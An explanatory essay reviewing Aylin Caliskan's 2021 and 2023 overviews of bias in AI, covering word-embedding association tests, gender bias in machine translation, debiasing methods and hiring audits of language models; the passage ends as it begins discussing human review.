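# Aylin Caliskan's overview essays on AI bias: Brookings (2021) and IJCAI (2023)

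## What are the two essays, and what do they argue?

Aylin Caliskan is a computer scientist who studies how AI systems pick up human prejudices from the text and images in their training data. In 2021 she was an assistant professor at George Washington University. By 2023 she had moved to the University of Washington, where she is now a tenured associate professor and co-directs the Tech Policy Lab, according to her home page, *Aylin Caliskan*. She is also a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank that first appointed her in 2021, according to its profile page, *Aylin Caliskan*. She has written two overviews of her research on bias, one for policymakers and one for AI researchers.

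The first essay is *Detecting and mitigating bias in natural language processing*, a report in Brookings' "AI and Bias" series. Brookings published it on May 10, 2021, according to George Washington University's *Dr. Caliskan publishes article for Brookings Institution "AI and Bias" series* (2021). The report is a little under 3,000 words long and has no equations, and its longest part covers what policymakers can do. According to its funding note, Microsoft supports the Brookings initiative behind the series, and Amazon, Google and Facebook give the institution general, unrestricted funding. All four companies also appear in the essay, mostly in critical passages. Brookings states that donations do not influence its findings.

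The second overview, *Artificial Intelligence, Bias, and Ethics* (2023), is on pages 7007 to 7013 of the proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The programme committee had invited Caliskan to speak in the conference's track for early-career researchers. The essay has five pages of text and two of references, and Caliskan declares a grant from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It surveys her own research programme rather than the field as a whole. She is an author of 27 of the 29 works in the reference list, and the other two are psychology papers from the 1990s.

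### How word embeddings work

Both essays start from the word embedding, a list of numbers that stands for a word. A program computes the list from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. The crudest way to do this is to count. Suppose that a program goes through a small collection of sentences and notes how often three job words occur close to four other words (the counts are invented):

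| | near "she" | near "he" | near "hospital" | near "bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 8 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| doctor | 3 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| engineer | 2 | 8 | 1 | 6 |

Each row is already a primitive embedding and can be treated as an arrow in four-dimensional space. The similarity between two words is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. With counts like these, the cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when the words share no neighbours. Here "nurse" and "doctor" score 0.83, "doctor" and "engineer" 0.59, and "nurse" and "engineer" 0.33. The first score mostly reflects the fact that nurses and doctors both work in hospitals, while the second comes mostly from the "he" column.

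Real embeddings are larger and harder to interpret. Caliskan's early experiments used GloVe, a popular set of embeddings computed from about 840 billion words of web text. It represents each of 2.2 million different words with 300 numbers. The method compresses the neighbour statistics into those 300 numbers, so no single number corresponds to "he" or "hospital" any longer, but words with similar neighbours are still close together.

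Stereotypes get in because the vectors are learned without labels, only from which words appear near each other. Those patterns reflect grammar, facts and prejudices, and the calculation doesn't distinguish between them. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) found both facts and prejudices in the same vectors (Caliskan then published under a double surname). The vectors accurately reflected employment patterns, as the strength of the association between 50 job words and female terms correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in those jobs in US labour statistics. They also reflected prejudice, with European American names closer to pleasant words than African American names were.

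One of the co-authors wrote in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a post on Princeton CITP's blog, that algorithms have no good way to tell innocuous associations from factual or objectionable ones. A reader named Harald Korneliussen commented that an article complaining about the link between men and programming would probably strengthen that link, because it also puts the words side by side.

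GloVe's embeddings are static, so a word has the same numbers wherever it appears. Later language models compute contextual embeddings, which change with the sentence. Caliskan argues in both essays that the associations also appear in contextual embeddings.

### The 2021 argument

The Brookings essay traces how bias spreads from human writing to AI applications. People write text that ties social groups to certain attributes, and word embeddings reproduce those ties. Companies then use the embeddings in applications such as web search, machine translation, résumé screening and essay grading, and the bias carries over into what these applications show and decide. Their output goes online, where developers collect it to train the next generation of embeddings. Caliskan calls this last step an "AI bias cycle".

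Caliskan has stronger support for the step from text to embeddings than for the step from embeddings to decisions. For the first, she could point to published measurements made with a statistical test she had developed with Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan. For the second, her leading case is a recruiting tool that Amazon trained on ten years of résumés. In 2015 the tool turned out to discriminate against women, frequently discarding résumés that contained words associated with them, and Amazon abandoned it. But Caliskan herself attributes the problem to Amazon's records, which included few women. The case is good evidence that a model trained on past hiring can discriminate against later applicants, but weak evidence about general-purpose embeddings, because the skewed résumés would explain the result without them.

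Her other example is more relevant, though it comes from two prompts rather than an experiment. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, answered a question about a doctor's gender by calling "doctor" a masculine noun, and answered the same question about a nurse with "It's female."

Caliskan asserts that the bias cycle exists but presents no measurements to demonstrate it. She lists biased output from applications, material from influence operations, and political advertising as content that might flow back into training data. She doesn't estimate how much of it does, or compare successive generations of a model to see whether their bias grew. The mechanism is plausible, but its strength depends on how much machine-written text developers collect and how well they filter it.

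Caliskan draws her policy conclusions from this chain. She argues against removing group associations from the embeddings because doing so would also remove information that applications need. She instead favors addressing bias through audits, standards, regulation and human review.

### The 2023 agenda

Two years later Caliskan set out her work as a research agenda with four parts:

1. Evaluate the associations and biases that AI systems learn from human society.
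2. Analyse how those associations reach the systems' outputs.
3. Assess the effects on society.
4. Examine the ethical implications.

The IJCAI essay keeps the bias cycle in this scheme as something to investigate, and makes the two-way transfer of information between society and AI an essential subject of the agenda. But nearly all the experiments it describes belong to the first two parts and measure models and their outputs. The essay reports much less about society, and mostly cites or infers harm there.

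The 2021 essay is about language. By 2023, Caliskan's group had extended its association tests to models that learn from images, either alone or together with captions. For example, she and Ryan Steed tested iGPT, an image model trained without labels on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures from the internet. The model reproduced harmless human associations, such as flowers with pleasantness, along with biases about race, gender, skin tone and weight.

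Caliskan co-wrote *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri, Durmus and colleagues, 2022), a study of generators that turn a written prompt into a picture. It found that the word "African" in a prompt produced objects in much worse condition than the word "American" did. A prompt for a disabled woman leading a meeting produced a visibly disabled woman listening to a meeting instead. When "blonde woman" replaced "disabled woman" in the prompt, the picture showed the woman leading the meeting.

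Two sets of experiments in the IJCAI essay show how the first two parts of the agenda fit together. One concerns a bias that psychologists had already documented in people, the tendency to equate "American" with "white". Caliskan and Robert Wolfe tested three models that connect images with text (CLIP, SLIP and BLIP). They used standardised photographs of people who identified as Asian, Black, Latina or Latino, or white, and measured how close each model placed the faces to certain words and phrases. The models placed white faces closer than other faces to words for the collective in-group, to patriotism and to being born in America. They placed white faces further from the idea of treating people of all races equally, which also matches earlier findings.

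The researchers then looked at the output of such systems. When asked questions about the photographs, a model identified white people as American and often associated Asian people with China. Automatic captions mentioned race for Asian and Black people but not for white people. An image generator given the prompt "an American person" lightened the skin of people of every race. The essay reports the direction of these results but not their size, so a reader cannot judge how strong the effects were. Still, the design suits the argument better than the Amazon case does, because the researchers looked for the association both inside the models and in their outputs in the same study.

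The other set of experiments concerns sexual objectification, in which people see a person as a body and disregard her emotions and other human traits. Wolfe, Yiwei Yang, Bill Howe and Caliskan examined nine models trained on images and captions from the web, using photographs of fully and partially clothed women from a psychological database. Clothing changed how well a model recognised the women's emotions, and maps of the image regions that influenced the model highlighted partially clothed areas of the body instead of the face. A captioning program mentioned emotion less often for the partially clothed women. Photographs of female scientists, doctors and executives were also more likely than those of men in the same jobs to match text with a sexual context.

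In the last experiment, the researchers gave two image generators prompts that named a girl of a stated age, from 12 to 18, and checked the results with a classifier that detects sexual content. The classifier flagged up to 73% of the images from VQGAN-CLIP and up to 42% of those from Stable Diffusion. For boys, the rate never exceeded 9%. The figures for girls are maximums, not averages, and they come from generators of 2023 or earlier. Still, the gap between girls and boys is far too wide to dismiss as noise, and it was measured in the generated images themselves rather than inferred from embeddings.

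### The Turkish example

Both essays use the same small test, which is to translate the Turkish pronoun *o* into English. *O* is the only third-person singular pronoun in Turkish and can mean he, she or it. The English translation usually has to pick one, and when the sentence gives no clue to gender, the translation system's choice shows which associations it has learned.

Caliskan's group first used the test in 2016. Google Translate turned the Turkish "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire." into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." The group then tried its 50 job words and got "he" for most of them and "she" for about a quarter. The gender lean of each word's embedding almost perfectly predicted the pronoun. This is better evidence for a link between embeddings and applications than anything in the Brookings essay, but it is still a correlation, and the translator and the embeddings could have learned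 the same pattern separately from similar text.

Google changed its translator in December 2018 so that, according to its announcement, a user who typed the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" would see both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes a later version of the feature. By Google's own measure, its bias reduction for Turkish to English rose from 60% to 95%, according to VentureBeat's *Google debuts AI in Google Translate that addresses gender bias*. Bias here meant choosing a gender that the source sentence doesn't specify.

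The Brookings essay leaves this history out. It reports that Google's system turned "O bir profesör. O bir öğretmen" into "He's a professor. She is a teacher." Both accounts may be true. Google's example is a single sentence and Caliskan's is a pair, which could be why the fix missed the pair. She uses the example to complain that companies do not disclose the everyday effects of their algorithms. Google's announcements partly answer that complaint, and she should have mentioned them.

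The IJCAI essay opens with the same doctor and nurse example, this time translated by ChatGPT, with the same result as in 2016. The example now supports a different argument. ChatGPT is a general-purpose language model, and Caliskan acknowledges that it attempts to mitigate bias, but it still reproduced the old pattern. The opening sentence draws on a fuller study, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns*, which covered Bengali and five other languages, including Turkish. In that study, ChatGPT assigned gender by both occupation and activity, so a person cooking became a woman and a person going to work became a man.

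Later tests mostly agree. Portillo-Palma and Alvarez-Vidal (2024), in *Gender Bias and Contextual Sensitivity in Machine Translation*, gave Turkish sentences about emotions to Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT and Gemini. They found gender bias in all four, though the language models did somewhat better when the context was clear. Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, built 3,950 test cases in six languages that lack gendered pronouns, including Turkish. In sentences about leadership and professional success, Google Translate and GPT-4 chose male pronouns four to six times as often as female ones.

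GPT-4 got 89% of the cases right when the context settled the answer, and almost none when it did not. The second test was strict, because the expected neutral translation used "one", as in "One is helpful and kind", which few English speakers would write. The researchers also trained a small open model, mBART-50, on examples of this kind. Its accuracy reached 87.6% on a test where GPT-4 scored 35.4%, though its general translation quality fell slightly. Targeted training can therefore reduce the failure, at least in a small model, but the GPT-4 in this comparison was a version from June 2023.

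The evidence for newer systems is less direct. In *Gender Resolution in Google Translate and ChatGPT*, Oprea (2025) had both systems translate 175 constructed sentences into five languages. ChatGPT offered alternative genders more often, but its first answer favored the masculine about as much as Google's did.

Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, tested 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google Translate, on 1,827 sentences in Basque, which has no grammatical gender. Every system favoured masculine job titles in Spanish and French. Housekeepers in the Basque Country are 96.5% female, yet the Spanish translations used the masculine form roughly 24 times as often as employment figures would predict. In Spanish, GPT-5's translations matched the real share of women across jobs most closely, with a correlation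 of 0.49, but still favoured masculine forms overall.

The Basque result is only partly comparable to the Turkish example of the doctor and the nurse. Spanish and French use the masculine as the default for a person of unknown gender, so grammar explains some of the preference for masculine forms, whereas English translations can use "they". Murillo and colleagues also tested job titles rather than pronouns, and developers have since released newer models. The masculine default has lasted from 2016 into the models of 2025, but these studies do not settle whether a model of late 2026 would still translate the Turkish pronoun as "he" for the doctor and "she" for the nurse.

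## How is the bias measured, and does it predict biased decisions?

Caliskan's tests adapt the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a psychological test from the 1990s that infers associations from how fast people sort words or pictures. Participants sort with two keys. In one round, words about men and science share one key, and words about women and the arts share the other. Another round pairs women with science and men with the arts. Psychologists read a faster time in the first round as a sign that the person associates men with science, even if they would deny it.

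### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces the IAT's reaction times with the cosine between two embeddings and keeps the rest of its design. It uses four lists of words. X and Y stand for two groups, such as men and women, and A and B stand for two concepts, such as science and arts. The IJCAI essay sets out the calculation in three steps.

The first step gives every group word w a score, which is positive if the word is closer to science and negative if it is closer to arts:

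s(w, A, B) = (average cosine between w and the words in A) − (average cosine between w and the words in B)

The second step compares the two groups and produces the effect size, d:

d = (average score of the words in X − average score of the words in Y) ÷ (standard deviation of the scores of all the words in X and Y)

Suppose two words for men score 0.12 and 0.08, and two words for women score −0.02 and −0.06. The men's words average 0.10 and the women's words −0.04, a difference of 0.14. Dividing that by the standard deviation of all four scores, 0.073, gives an effect size d of about 1.9. By the usual benchmarks, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

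If every score were divided by ten, the averages would differ by only 0.014, but the standard deviation would shrink to 0.0073, so d would still be 1.9. A large d means that the two groups of words are well separated relative to the spread of the scores, even if the gap between their averages is small. When the groups are of equal size, d can never exceed 2, because the standard deviation covers both groups together and so grows as the gap widens.

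The third step is a permutation test, which estimates how easily chance could produce the result. A program repeatedly reshuffles the group words into two new lists of equal size and counts how often the reshuffled lists differ by more than the real ones. Four words can form only six such groupings. The real grouping in the example has the largest difference of the six, but a random draw would still pick it one time in six, which is far from statistically significant. The test therefore needs longer lists, such as two lists of eight words, which allow 12,870 groupings.

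Caliskan's main example in the essay is an effect size (d) of 1.24 for the association of men with science and women with arts. That is large by the usual benchmarks, but d alone doesn't show how wide the gap in cosine similarity is. She lists the limitations of effect sizes among the problems her group is still working on.

A variant, the single-category WEAT, measures one word at a time. It subtracts the word's average cosine similarity to a list of female terms from its average similarity to a list of male terms, then divides by the standard deviation of all those similarities. "Scientist" is closer to the male terms, with an effect size (d) of 0.80. Caliskan and her co-authors ran this test on whole vocabularies and found that 77% of the 1,000 most frequent words were closer to the male terms than to the female terms, including words that leaned only slightly.

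The words most associated with men were typically verbs, such as "fight" and "overpower", while those most associated with women were typically adjectives and adverbs, such as "giving" and "emotionally". When the researchers grouped the top 1,000 words for each gender by meaning, the male groups included engineering, cars, religion, sports and violence, while the female groups included appearance, kitchen terms, slurs and sexual content.

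Wei Guo and Caliskan's version of the test for contextual embeddings pools many measurements in a statistical model to estimate the overall size of a bias. They found biased associations in every English language model they studied, and the associations were strong for African American and Mexican American women.

### Did the WEAT validate the IAT?

Caliskan's claim in the 2023 essay that the WEAT "also validated the IAT" is too strong. Embeddings did reproduce associations that the IAT had found in people, which is informative because a program with no attitudes of its own found the same patterns in text. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) concluded more cautiously in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* that mere exposure to everyday language might account for the biases. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* supports this explanation,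 reporting that many of the associations found on implicit tests are also reflected in how often words occur together, even in children's books and television shows.

But people also use the IAT to measure individual prejudice, and justifying that use requires evidence that people with higher scores behave differently. The WEAT can't provide that evidence because it gives one score for a body of text that many people wrote.

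The direct evidence that IAT scores predict behaviour is weak. An early meta-analysis, *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), covered 14,900 people and found an average correlation of 0.274 between IAT scores and behaviour, judgments and physiological responses. Asking people about their attitudes predicted these outcomes better, with an average correlation of 0.361. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* later found an average correlation of 0.079 between the IAT and 250 outcomes, which accounts for well under 1% of the variation in an outcome, compared with about 7.5% for the 2009 figure. The two analyses used different outcomes, so the second doesn't simply correct the first.

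Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), a critical blog post, adds that the IAT predicts little that self-reports don't. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias* is milder, calling the test's predictive validity for real-world discrimination modest and noting that even small effects may matter for society. It also notes that prediction depends on how closely the test corresponds to the behaviour being predicted. This correspondence also matters for the WEAT.

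### Do associations pass into decisions?

The WEAT is an upstream measure because it tests only the embeddings inside a model. A downstream measure tests what an application produces or decides. In both essays, Caliskan assumes that bias in the embeddings carries over into the application. Researchers can test this by changing the embeddings and checking how the application's results change.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether bias measured in word embeddings predicts bias in applications that use them, across hundreds of trained models. They made static embeddings more or less stereotyped, either by removing sentences from the training text or by moving word vectors closer together or further apart after training. For each version, they measured the WEAT effect size and the bias of an application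 that used the embeddings. One application matched pronouns to the people they refer to, and the others detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

They found no correlation that held across tasks, languages and methods. Pronoun resolution came closest, with a moderate correlation for one type of embedding (word2vec) and none for the other (fastText). In English hate speech detection, the two types of embedding started out with opposite biases. With fastText, the detector's precision (the share of flagged tweets that really were hateful) was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower. The researchers concluded that the WEAT is useful for studying human texts, but developers shouldn't rely on it to measure bias in their models.

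The comparison was flawed, though, because the WEAT lists covered topics such as mathematics and the arts, while the pronoun test was about jobs. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the experiment with word lists drawn from the application's own test data. For pronoun resolution, the correlation with the WEAT was between 0.83 and 0.91, up from between −0.22 and 0.11 with the original lists. For hate speech detection, matching the lists barely raised the correlations, which were small or absent.

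Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a pronoun resolver has to link "he" or "she" to a job, which is almost exactly what the WEAT measures, whereas whether a tweet is hateful depends on the whole message, not just on whether it contains a hateful word. Even in pronoun resolution, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero left a clear gap between how well the resolver handled stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. So the WEAT can predict a decision that closely resembles the association it measures, but there is much less reason to trust it for more complicated decisions.

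These experiments used static embeddings. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested RoBERTa, a language model with contextual embeddings. Developers usually train a model like RoBERTa on a huge general collection of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples for one task. The researchers altered the model between these two stages and checked whether this changed the finished application.

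One task was to identify a person's occupation from an online biography with the pronouns removed. The model recognised male surgeons more reliably than female ones. Removing gender associations before fine-tuning reduced the bias measured at that stage, but surgeons whose biographies had used "he" were still 1.3 times as likely to be labelled correctly as those whose biographies had used "she". Skipping the general training lowered the model's accuracy from 86% to 80% and left nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations (the correlation was 0.93).

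The fine-tuning data explained most of the difference. Where the share of women's biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of women's to men's chances of a correct label was 6.5% higher. A large reduction in upstream bias corresponded to a change of only 0.5% in that ratio. The second task, detecting toxic comments, gave a similar result, though upstream bias had a somewhat larger effect.

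The result fits the 2021 essay's Amazon example, in which the hiring tool learned from the company's own past résumés. But Steed and colleagues also found that resampling the data to even out the numbers of men and women in each occupation hardly changed the pre-trained model's bias. Their explanation is that resampling changes how often words appear but not the sentences around them.

### Caliskan's newer metric

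Caliskan's group has since tried to build an upstream measure that does predict output. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, acknowledge that no earlier upstream measure for text-generating models had shown a strong relationship with the text those models produce. Their Relative Probability Association Metric gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "These words are associated: man and", and records how likely the model is to continue with each word on a list. It then rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1. If "math" and "poetry" were the only words on the list, with chances of 0.2% and 0.1%, their scores would be 0.67 and 0.33. The researchers think the metric works better than its predecessors because this rescaling makes it relative.

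In the most direct test, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, rated the pleasantness of 399 words from one to five, and these ratings correlated with its RPAM scores at 0.73 (one word dropped out because the model gave no usable answer). RPAM also reproduced all ten original WEAT associations in each of the three models tested.

This is real progress on prediction, but it is still some way from predicting biased decisions. The 399 words were mostly non-social, and rating how pleasant a word is is quite different from choosing between job applicants. The main experiments used Mistral-7B and GPT-2, which are small and old by 2026 standards. Human ratings of the same words, published in 1986, had a correlation of 0.89 with the chat model's answers and predicted them better than RPAM did. The researchers had tuned the sentence templates on GPT-2 partly with the WEAT word lists, so the perfect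 score on those lists is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Associations and decisions in chatbots

Many commercial models don't give outsiders access to their embeddings or probabilities, so researchers have run the association test through prompts instead. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024; published in a journal in 2025 as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*), Bai, Wang and colleagues gave eight models lists of words and asked them to write one of two names or group labels next to each word. GPT-4 had done almost perfectly on a standard test of open prejudice, responding to 98% of the ambiguous questions by saying there wasn't enough information to answer. But in one run of the word task, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". Across the eight models,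 19 of 21 stereotypes showed up.

The researchers also had the models make decisions, such as which of two candidates should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. GPT-4 was more likely to suggest the white candidate for the executive job. The odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high when the association score was at its maximum as when it showed no bias, a difference of one point. GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time with a yes or no.

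This is the best evidence that chatbots' associations are linked to their decisions, but the design probably makes the link look stronger than it is. GPT-4 did the word task and made the decision in the same prompt, so its first answer could have influenced its second. The prompt-based score predicted decisions better than embeddings did, but those embeddings came from a separate OpenAI model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well GPT-4's own embeddings would have predicted them.

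A study of social class measured models' associations and decisions separately and found no reliable link between them. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Chilean surnames that signal high or ordinary status. Each model first divided 100 points among possible backgrounds for a surname, such as more and less prestigious universities. Seven clearly gave more points to high-status backgrounds for elite surnames than for common ones. The models then scored invented applicants, who differed only in name, for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid.

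For five models, the effect of an elite surname on decisions was small enough to count as practically zero, and the other three showed no consistent advantage for elite surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, a gap of 62 points, but its decisions differed by only 0.01 points. Across the models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was only 0.20 (p = 0.63).

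That correlation is very imprecise because it rests on eight models. The data are compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. The stronger finding is that a model can have a marked stereotype that barely affects its decisions when it has relevant evidence about the applicant. The study is a single-author preprint with synthetic applicants, and its planned robustness checks were never run because the budget ran out. It tested only class bias, so it provides no direct evidence about race or gender.

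### Hiring audits with the opposite bias

Hiring audits test decisions directly instead of measuring associations. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of applicants who differed only in whether their names were distinctively Black or white. Each model decided whether to offer each applicant a phone interview, for 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. An earlier field experiment with employers found a gap of 1.6 points.

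No later model significantly favoured white names. Most favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and the rest showed no clear difference. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

Gao and colleagues think the reversal came from the training that companies use to align models with human values. That is plausible, since the shifts on race and gender tend to go together, but they inferred it from release dates and had only one model from before the change. The audit also had the models judge applicants one at a time, the format in which Bai and colleagues found less bias, so a system that ranks candidates against each other could behave differently.

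The direction of the effect also varies. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models scored résumés lower with a name than without one. One Gemini model did this to a weakly qualified applicant whether the name was Black, Hispanic or white, while a Claude model scored a well-qualified applicant higher with either a male or a female name than with no name.

Models still make stereotyped associations. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* found them across medical topics, and they were stronger in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Chat than in a much smaller model. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that alignment training amplifies implicit bias in what models write, even though the models look unbiased when tested openly. Reasoning before answering may reduce this bias, as *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language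 Models* (2026) reports, but Gao and colleagues had switched reasoning off in the GPT-5 models they tested. None of these hiring audits measured associations and decisions in the same models, but predicting the hiring results from the stereotypes alone would have given the wrong direction for most of the newer models.

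## Why did Caliskan reject debiasing, and do her alternatives work?

Debiasing a word embedding means editing it to remove stereotyped associations. In the Brookings essay, Caliskan calls this "not a feasible solution". She would rather leave the associations in place and have people catch the unfair decisions that result. Later research supports her doubts about the early debiasing methods, but her own group has since found that people are poor at catching a biased AI.

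### How debiasing works

The best-known method comes from Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* They took pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one embedding from the other, and found that the differences pointed in much the same direction. They treated this as a gender direction. For each word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they then removed the part of the embedding that lies along it:

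new w = w − (w · g) g

Here w is the word's embedding, g is the gender direction scaled to length 1, and w · g measures how far w points along g. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "grandmother", keep their component along g.

The invented counts for "nurse", "doctor" and "engineer" show the effect. In that table the gender direction is the "she" column minus the "he" column, so the formula replaces each job's two counts with their average:

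| | near "she" | near "he" | near "hospital" | near "bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| doctor | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| engineer | 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Removing the stereotype has also removed the only difference between "nurse" and "doctor". Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so the two words would still differ, but Caliskan worried about this kind of loss.

### Her case against it

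Caliskan's first premise is that embeddings contain facts that applications need, such as the share of women in each occupation. This example is awkward for her, because the information that most nurses are women also leads translation software to write "she is a nurse". A program that answers questions about the labour market needs that information, but a program that screens résumés has no good use for it. So the premise is a reason to debias for some applications and not for others.

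She also points out that word embeddings can mix social gender with grammatical gender. The Spanish word for "table" is feminine and appears next to feminine articles and adjectives, so its embedding can lean female because of grammar alone. Subtracting a gender direction could therefore damage the grammar. This is a real problem for languages with grammatical gender, but not for English, the language of most of her evidence. In the IJCAI essay, Caliskan cites her later work with Shiva Omrani Sabbaghi on separating the two signals to measure bias. If researchers can separate them well enough to measure bias, they may also be able to reduce it.

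Another premise is that embeddings probably contain undiscovered properties. That would be an objection to almost any change to a model, including the better training data that Caliskan recommends. It is a good reason to test a model before and after changing it.

Finally, she argues that removing every known group association would leave embeddings unable to represent the world or support applications. She is probably right, but Bolukbasi and colleagues had proposed only removing gender from words that should be gender-neutral.

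These premises show that debiasing has a drawback, but not that it is impossible, and Caliskan doesn't measure how large the drawback is. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested their edited embeddings on standard word similarity and analogy tasks and found almost no loss of quality. But those tests weren't designed to check whether an embedding still reflects who works in which job, so they don't measure the drawback either.

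Joanna Bryson, Caliskan's co-author on the original embedding study, had already raised this objection in a July 2016 blog post, *Should we let someone use AI to delete human bias?* She thought that exposure to edited language might change how people talk and think, perhaps for the better, but she asked who would choose the new norms, whether people wanted technology companies to do it, and whether the law would regulate those companies. She also worried that an AI that used words differently from people would be harder to understand, although she allowed that making a machine conspicuously artificial might be a form of transparency. Her group preferred to give people measurements so that they could change their culture deliberately.

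Arvind Narayanan, the third author, took a similar view in Princeton University's *Biased bots* (2017). He said designers should treat biases as part of the language and find an explicit way to decide which are acceptable, rather than trying to "sanitize or eliminate" them.

Bryson's question about who sets the norms is harder to answer than Caliskan's objections, because a better algorithm wouldn't settle it. It plays little part in Caliskan's 2021 case against debiasing, which is mostly about lost information. Companies have since taken on the norm-setting role that worried Bryson, by training chatbots to follow values the companies choose.

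### Did debiasing remove the bias?

Caliskan's argument omits the most damaging evidence against the 2016 method. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the words that had leaned most strongly male or female before debiasing and had a program sort their debiased embeddings into two groups. More than 90% of the words were still grouped with others that had originally leaned the same way. A classifier trained on some of the debiased words also predicted the original leaning of the rest with about 89% accuracy.

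The invented table shows how this can happen. "Nurse" no longer leans towards "she", which was the most visible sign of the stereotype, but it is still close to "hospital" and far from "bridge". If other words that used to lean female are also close to "hospital", a program can group them with "nurse" by their shared neighbours, without using the gender direction.

Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, give debiasing somewhat more credit. Their program groups first names by their embeddings and then searches for words that are unusually close to each group, so nobody has to choose in advance which stereotypes to test. In the debiased embedding, the groups still split strongly by gender, as expected, since most first names indicate gender. But the program found far fewer significant associations between the most gendered groups of names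 and other words. Debiasing had weakened many stereotypes without erasing the gender information behind them.

Steed and colleagues (2022) found that a large reduction in upstream bias hardly changed the finished application. This supports Caliskan's conclusion, because developers may gain little from debiasing a model. But it weakens her premise that biased embeddings cause the harm, since reducing that bias should then have reduced the harm.

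For that task, the application's own training data is a better explanation for the bias than the recovery of bias hidden by superficial debiasing, a problem Gonen and Goldberg had found. The same pattern of bias appeared even when Steed and colleagues skipped the general training.

### Editing newer models

Researchers have since applied the idea of a gender direction to large language models. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used models to choose which applicants to interview. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female applicants. They located directions for race and gender in the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt, and neutralised them while the model made its decision. The gaps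 fell below 2.5% in every test and were usually under 1%, and the models largely kept their general performance.

This is close to what Caliskan had called infeasible. It differs in that the edit can be limited to one kind of decision, so other tasks can still use the information. It also acts on the model that makes the decision, with no later training that could bring the bias back. But it requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of commercial chatbots don't have. Retraining is another option, and the small translation model that Zahraei and Emami retrained in 2025 also lost only a little general translation quality.

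Caliskan's position has softened. In the 2023 essay, she no longer calls debiasing infeasible, but writes that its effectiveness will be limited until researchers better understand how bias shows up in AI. She went further that October in an interview published by AIhub, a website about AI research. She said that technical fixes at the model level might be able to balance how social groups are represented, although this is "not trivial" (Rafai, 2023, *Interview with Aylin Caliskan*).

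Caliskan thought generative models themselves needed changing because a biased picture or sentence is itself the harm, whereas someone can check and correct the decisions of a system that screens applicants. This reason hardly appears in the 2021 essay. She was not optimistic, and said that after working on the problem since 2015 she didn't think researchers had made much progress.

Caliskan's question had changed by 2026, when she, Hodel and colleagues suggested that the issue may be less whether harmful associations can be mitigated upstream than how to do it effectively. Their new metric predicted some of what models write, but they tested no mitigation, and the prediction doesn't prove that changing what the metric measures would change the output. Caliskan's home page now lists "mitigation techniques" among the things she develops.

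### Can people correct a biased AI?

In 2021 Caliskan proposed instead that a diverse group of experts work with AI systems to expose and handle their biases, following agreed standards and ethical principles. She also wanted to train a new workforce specialising in AI and ethics. People who review or make the final decision in this way are called humans in the loop.

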